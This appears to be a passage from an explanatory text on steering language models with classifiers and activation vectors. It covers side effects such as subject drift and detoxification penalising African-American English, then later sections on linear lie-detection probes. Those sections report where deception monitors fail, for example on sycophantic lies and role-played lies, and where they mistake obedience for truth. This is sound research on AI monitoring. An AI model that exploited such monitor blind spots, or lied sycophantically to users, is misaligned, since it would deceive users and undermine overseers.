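The third text shows blindness, because it is a false version of the positive text and still scores 2. The fourth shows leakage, because it is a neutral text about food and scores as high as a positive text about something else. Adding 0.5 · w to a state raises sentiment by 1 but also makes the text more about food. Because accuracy does not affect the score, the classifier does not penalize a text that becomes false during steering.

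Most directions are nearly at right angles to the classifier's weight vector w. In 1,024 dimensions, a push in a random direction typically changes the score by about 3% as much as an equally long push along w. But the directions for properties of text aren't random, and they can align more closely with w. Sentiment and politeness, for example, share vocabulary, and a training set can link properties that otherwise have little in common.

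### Changing the subject

PPLM's samples for the prompt "The chicken" show that steering can achieve a target sentiment by changing the subject. Positive steering produced the restaurant review mentioned earlier, while negative steering turned "chicken" into "chickenpox" and produced text about an epidemic and a bad flu season. For the prompt "The country", negative steering produced a story about prisoners and toxic waste.

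Dathathri and colleagues generated the steered and unsteered texts from the same random seed. The unsteered text about the chicken also drifted, from a grill to a building project in Portland, so steering did not cause all of the drift. Their annotators rated sentiment and fluency but not whether a text stayed on its subject, so a text that drifted to chickenpox still counts as a success in the published rates.

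Even a perfect classifier would change the subject. Suppose that the unsteered model continues "The chicken" with one of three subjects, and that the shares of positive and negative texts differ between them:

| Subject | Unsteered | Positive share | Negative share | Given positive | Given negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming or local news | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Restaurant review | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
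| Disease | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule. Restaurant reviews rise from 20% of texts to 69% when the text has to be positive, because most of the model's praise for chicken is in those reviews. Sampling from p(x|a) means accepting this change in subject, so a user who wants a cheerful text about farming also has to condition on the subject.

### Side effects of detoxification

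Leakage can do more harm when the unintended property is a dialect or the mention of a minority. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested PPLM and three other methods on the version of GPT-2 that PPLM was built for. Xu, Pathak and colleagues trained the toxicity classifiers on online comments, then measured the perplexity of non-toxic tweets under each detoxified model. One set of tweets was in African-American English, a second contained the same messages in White-aligned English, and a third contained identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

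PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets with identity terms. The model therefore typically gave each actual token about half its previous probability in the first set and about a quarter in the second. Some of the increase probably came from steering tweets with a classifier trained on comments, but that affects both sets.

Xu and colleagues report how perplexity on tweets in African-American English changes as the strength of GeDi, which steers with a second language model, increases. Before detoxification, perplexity was already about three times as high as on equivalent tweets outside the dialect. At the highest strength, it was almost 400 times as high.

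They also gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with unsteered GPT-2's. Every method reduced toxicity, but the quality of the continuations was consistently lower for African-American English, especially in how well they stayed on topic. The same happened with a filter that used PPLM's classifier to choose the least toxic of ten unsteered texts. The filter never alters a hidden state, so some of the harm must come from the classifier itself.

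Xu and colleagues blame the training labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments are attacks on minorities, so identity terms are common among the toxic examples. A classifier trained on these labels gives positive weight to the dialect and the identity terms, and steering against toxicity then steers against them too. This explanation fits the results, though Xu and colleagues did not test it by retraining the classifiers on corrected labels.

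Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on text from which they had removed toxic documents. Before filtering, loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was almost the same for Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more for the sentences about female actors. Filtering also raised loss more for tweets in African-American English than for those in White-aligned English. Welbl and colleagues did not run this test on PPLM.

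They also prove that a severe bias can have little effect on perplexity. If a filter has at least probability ε of keeping any given text, it can raise the loss per token of an n-token text by at most −ln(ε)/n. A filter that rejected 99% of texts about female actors and none about male actors would add at most 0.046 to the loss per token of a 100-token text. Perplexity would rise by less than 5%, even though the model would almost never write about female actors. The large increases that Xu and colleagues found are therefore clear signs of harm, but a small increase would not have shown that a method was harmless.

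### Steering one behaviour and measuring 67

Later studies have measured side effects much more broadly, mostly with additive steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used the mean difference to steer about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness or taking the initiative, one at a time in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Another language model then rated every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours in their list.

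Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median side effect changed the rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of steering strengths that left the text intact. Random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007 points, so general disturbance of the model can't explain the side effects. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became either longer and more explanatory or terser.

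In these experiments, the similarity between two behaviours' steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, although the simple account based on angles implies that similar vectors should produce large ones. One reason is that side effects need not be symmetrical. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this.

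Such asymmetry is possible when the vector that steers a behaviour differs from the one that detects it. Suppose behaviour A has steering vector (1, 0) and probe (1, −1), while behaviour B has steering vector (1, 2) and probe (1, 1). Adding A's steering vector changes B's score by (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1, but adding B's steering vector changes A's score by (1, 2) · (1, −1) = −1. The angle between the two steering vectors is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict both results.

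The layers between the intervention and the output also transform the steering vector. Ong and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map from the steered layer to a later one, using only unsteered text, and compared the transformed vector with probes at the later layer. Among the tenth of side effects that this method predicted to be largest, it got the direction of the change right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The right-angle test is therefore informative, but only when it compares the appropriate vectors at the appropriate layer. A common safety test, which checks that a steering vector has a low cosine with the model's refusal direction, did not identify the vectors that left refusals unchanged.

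*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma-2, with measures including knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. No method that altered hidden states produced the requested properties more strongly than a written prompt without causing more side effects overall. Some weak interventions improved unrelated abilities, but steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gains. This suggests that the vectors for different properties overlap, because the effects of mere damage to the model would not depend on the direction of steering.

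The mean difference did badly in these tests. On the smaller model, it raised the rating for the requested property by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered the answer's relevance by 0.27 and its fluency by 0.26. A prompt raised the property by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. When the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the mean difference had the same effect on the property but lowered relevance and fluency more than twice as much. The linear probe's direction did even worse, improving the combined rating by less than 0.1.

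### Several classifiers at once

A user can try to prevent drift by adding a second classifier. Dathathri and colleagues combined a list of political words with the sentiment classifier. The word list kept both published samples within politics, but the subject still changed with the sentiment. The positive sample discusses women's participation, and the negative one discusses the damage from the 2008 financial crisis. They give only samples for such combinations, so it is unknown how much combining them weakens control over each attribute.

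With two linear classifiers A and B, the gradient of log p_A + log p_B with respect to a hidden state points along

(1 − p_A) · w_A + (1 − p_B) · w_B

Multiplying the probabilities usefully gives more weight to the attribute that the text lacks. But if the two weight vectors point in partly opposite directions, a push along one lowers the other's score. Suppose both vectors have length 1, the cosine between them is −0.5, and the text is clearly political (p_A = 0.9) but not yet positive (p_B = 0.1). The push is then 0.1 · w_A + 0.9 · w_B, which raises the sentiment score by 0.85 and lowers the politics score by 0.35. Once the two probabilities are equal, a push along the sum of the vectors raises each score half as fast as an equally long push along that classifier's own vector.

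Making the vectors perpendicular removes this conflict from the scores, but it may still appear in the text. Ong and colleagues cite a study of personality traits in which perpendicular vectors still interfered with each other, as we would expect if later layers mix the two directions again.

Agarwal tested whether steering towards one of PoolBench's attributes also raised a neighbouring one. Most attributes responded too weakly to compare. For the other four (narrative, planning, bureaucratic style and deference), the ratio of the neighbour's increase to the target's was generally close to or below 1. Agarwal calls this reasonably specific steering, but a ratio close to 1 means that the neighbour rose about as much as the target. How accurately an attribute was detected did not predict how specifically it could be steered.

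### Truth probes and other kinds of lying

People who want to monitor language models for deception often train a probe on simple false statements and hope it will also detect lies. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using logistic regression on averaged hidden states. This is the same design as PPLM's classifier, but applied to a middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The study covered five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four and often worked on more elaborate deception, such as concealing insider trading.

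The probes did barely better than chance on two other kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first was sycophantic lying, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the second, the user asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so Ying and colleagues counted a true statement as the lie. A probe for literal truth should rank statements of this second kind in reverse, with an AUROC near 0, so a result near 0.5 means that the probes did not consistently follow either literal truth or the user's expectations.

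The ordinary angles between the probes' weight vectors are a poor guide to these failures when hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If the two numbers in the state are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1, the probes' scores have a correlation of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, because both depend mainly on the first number. Ying and colleagues adjusted the cosine for variance in this way and used it to predict how well a probe trained on one kind of truth would work on another, with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Two classifiers at right angles can therefore detect largely the same thing, and a classifier fails to capture a property only if the property doesn't change its score in real text.

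von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for leakage in linear lie detectors from earlier work. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count the false answers given in a role as lies, because a user would read the same false content either way.

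Most of the detectors seemed to work, but the role's instructions alone were enough to identify the lies. von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed the true and the false answers after the same instructions. In a further test, they set truth against obedience. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and write the answer in square brackets, and the detector had to rank the correct but disobedient "(13)" above the wrong but obedient "[11]". The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B include:

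| Training data | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements made under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| First row plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

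The detectors in the first four rows nearly always rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful. In ordinary training data, a false answer also disobeys the developer's general instruction to be honest, so a detector can rely on disobedience instead of falsehood. von Klinski and colleagues broke this link by training the detector in the last row on additional examples with instructions to give a wrong answer. Its perfect score on the last test is unsurprising, since that training targeted the same weakness, but its improvement on role-played answers is more impressive because it was not trained on those roles.

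### Adding classifiers or an "other" class

Training more classifiers could capture properties that a single one misses. A set of k classifiers with independent weight vectors cannot detect changes in d − k dimensions, compared with d − 1 for one classifier, so 20 classifiers on GPT-2's states would still miss 1,004. However, hidden states vary mainly along far fewer than d directions. Ying and colleagues estimate fewer than 100 for their texts, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A well-chosen set of classifiers could therefore cover much of the variation that occurs in practice.

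The harder problem is getting labels for properties nobody has thought of. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lying together, and it did well on each, but they warn that "coverage is never guaranteed". Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers, includes a group of lies about hazardous knowledge. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected these. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that training on mixed data requires labelled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model nobody has yet caught deceiving.

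Testing for known weaknesses doesn't solve this either. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe had near-perfect AUROCs in all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for misleading cues, but an AUROC of only 0.171 on role-played answers after the same instructions. Some other cue, which the researchers have not identified, must have caused the probe to fail.

A linear classifier learns an "other" class from particular examples, as it does any class, so that class detects texts that resemble those examples and can miss new kinds of text. Suppose the classes "true", "false" and "other" have the weight vectors (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A new kind of deception that moves the averaged hidden state by (0, 0, 5) leaves all three scores, and therefore all three probabilities, unchanged. A measure of distance from the training texts would respond to this change, but it isn't a linear score,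 and it would also flag harmless texts that are new.

Limiting which directions a probe can use may help more than adding classes. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) finds the main directions along which a model's states differ between harmful and harmless personas, then trains probes for deception and sycophancy using only those directions. These probes transferred better between datasets than probes trained on the full hidden states, but they cannot detect anything outside the chosen directions.

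A direction that detects falsehoods across more datasets doesn't necessarily steer the model better. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along a truth direction shared by all their datasets and along directions specific to single datasets, then measured how strongly the model preferred correct answers to factual questions. Most of the specific directions slightly strengthened this preference, while the shared direction weakened it. They suggest that the shared direction may be a mixture of specific ones, which would make it useful for detecting falsehoods even if the model doesn't use it to produce answers.
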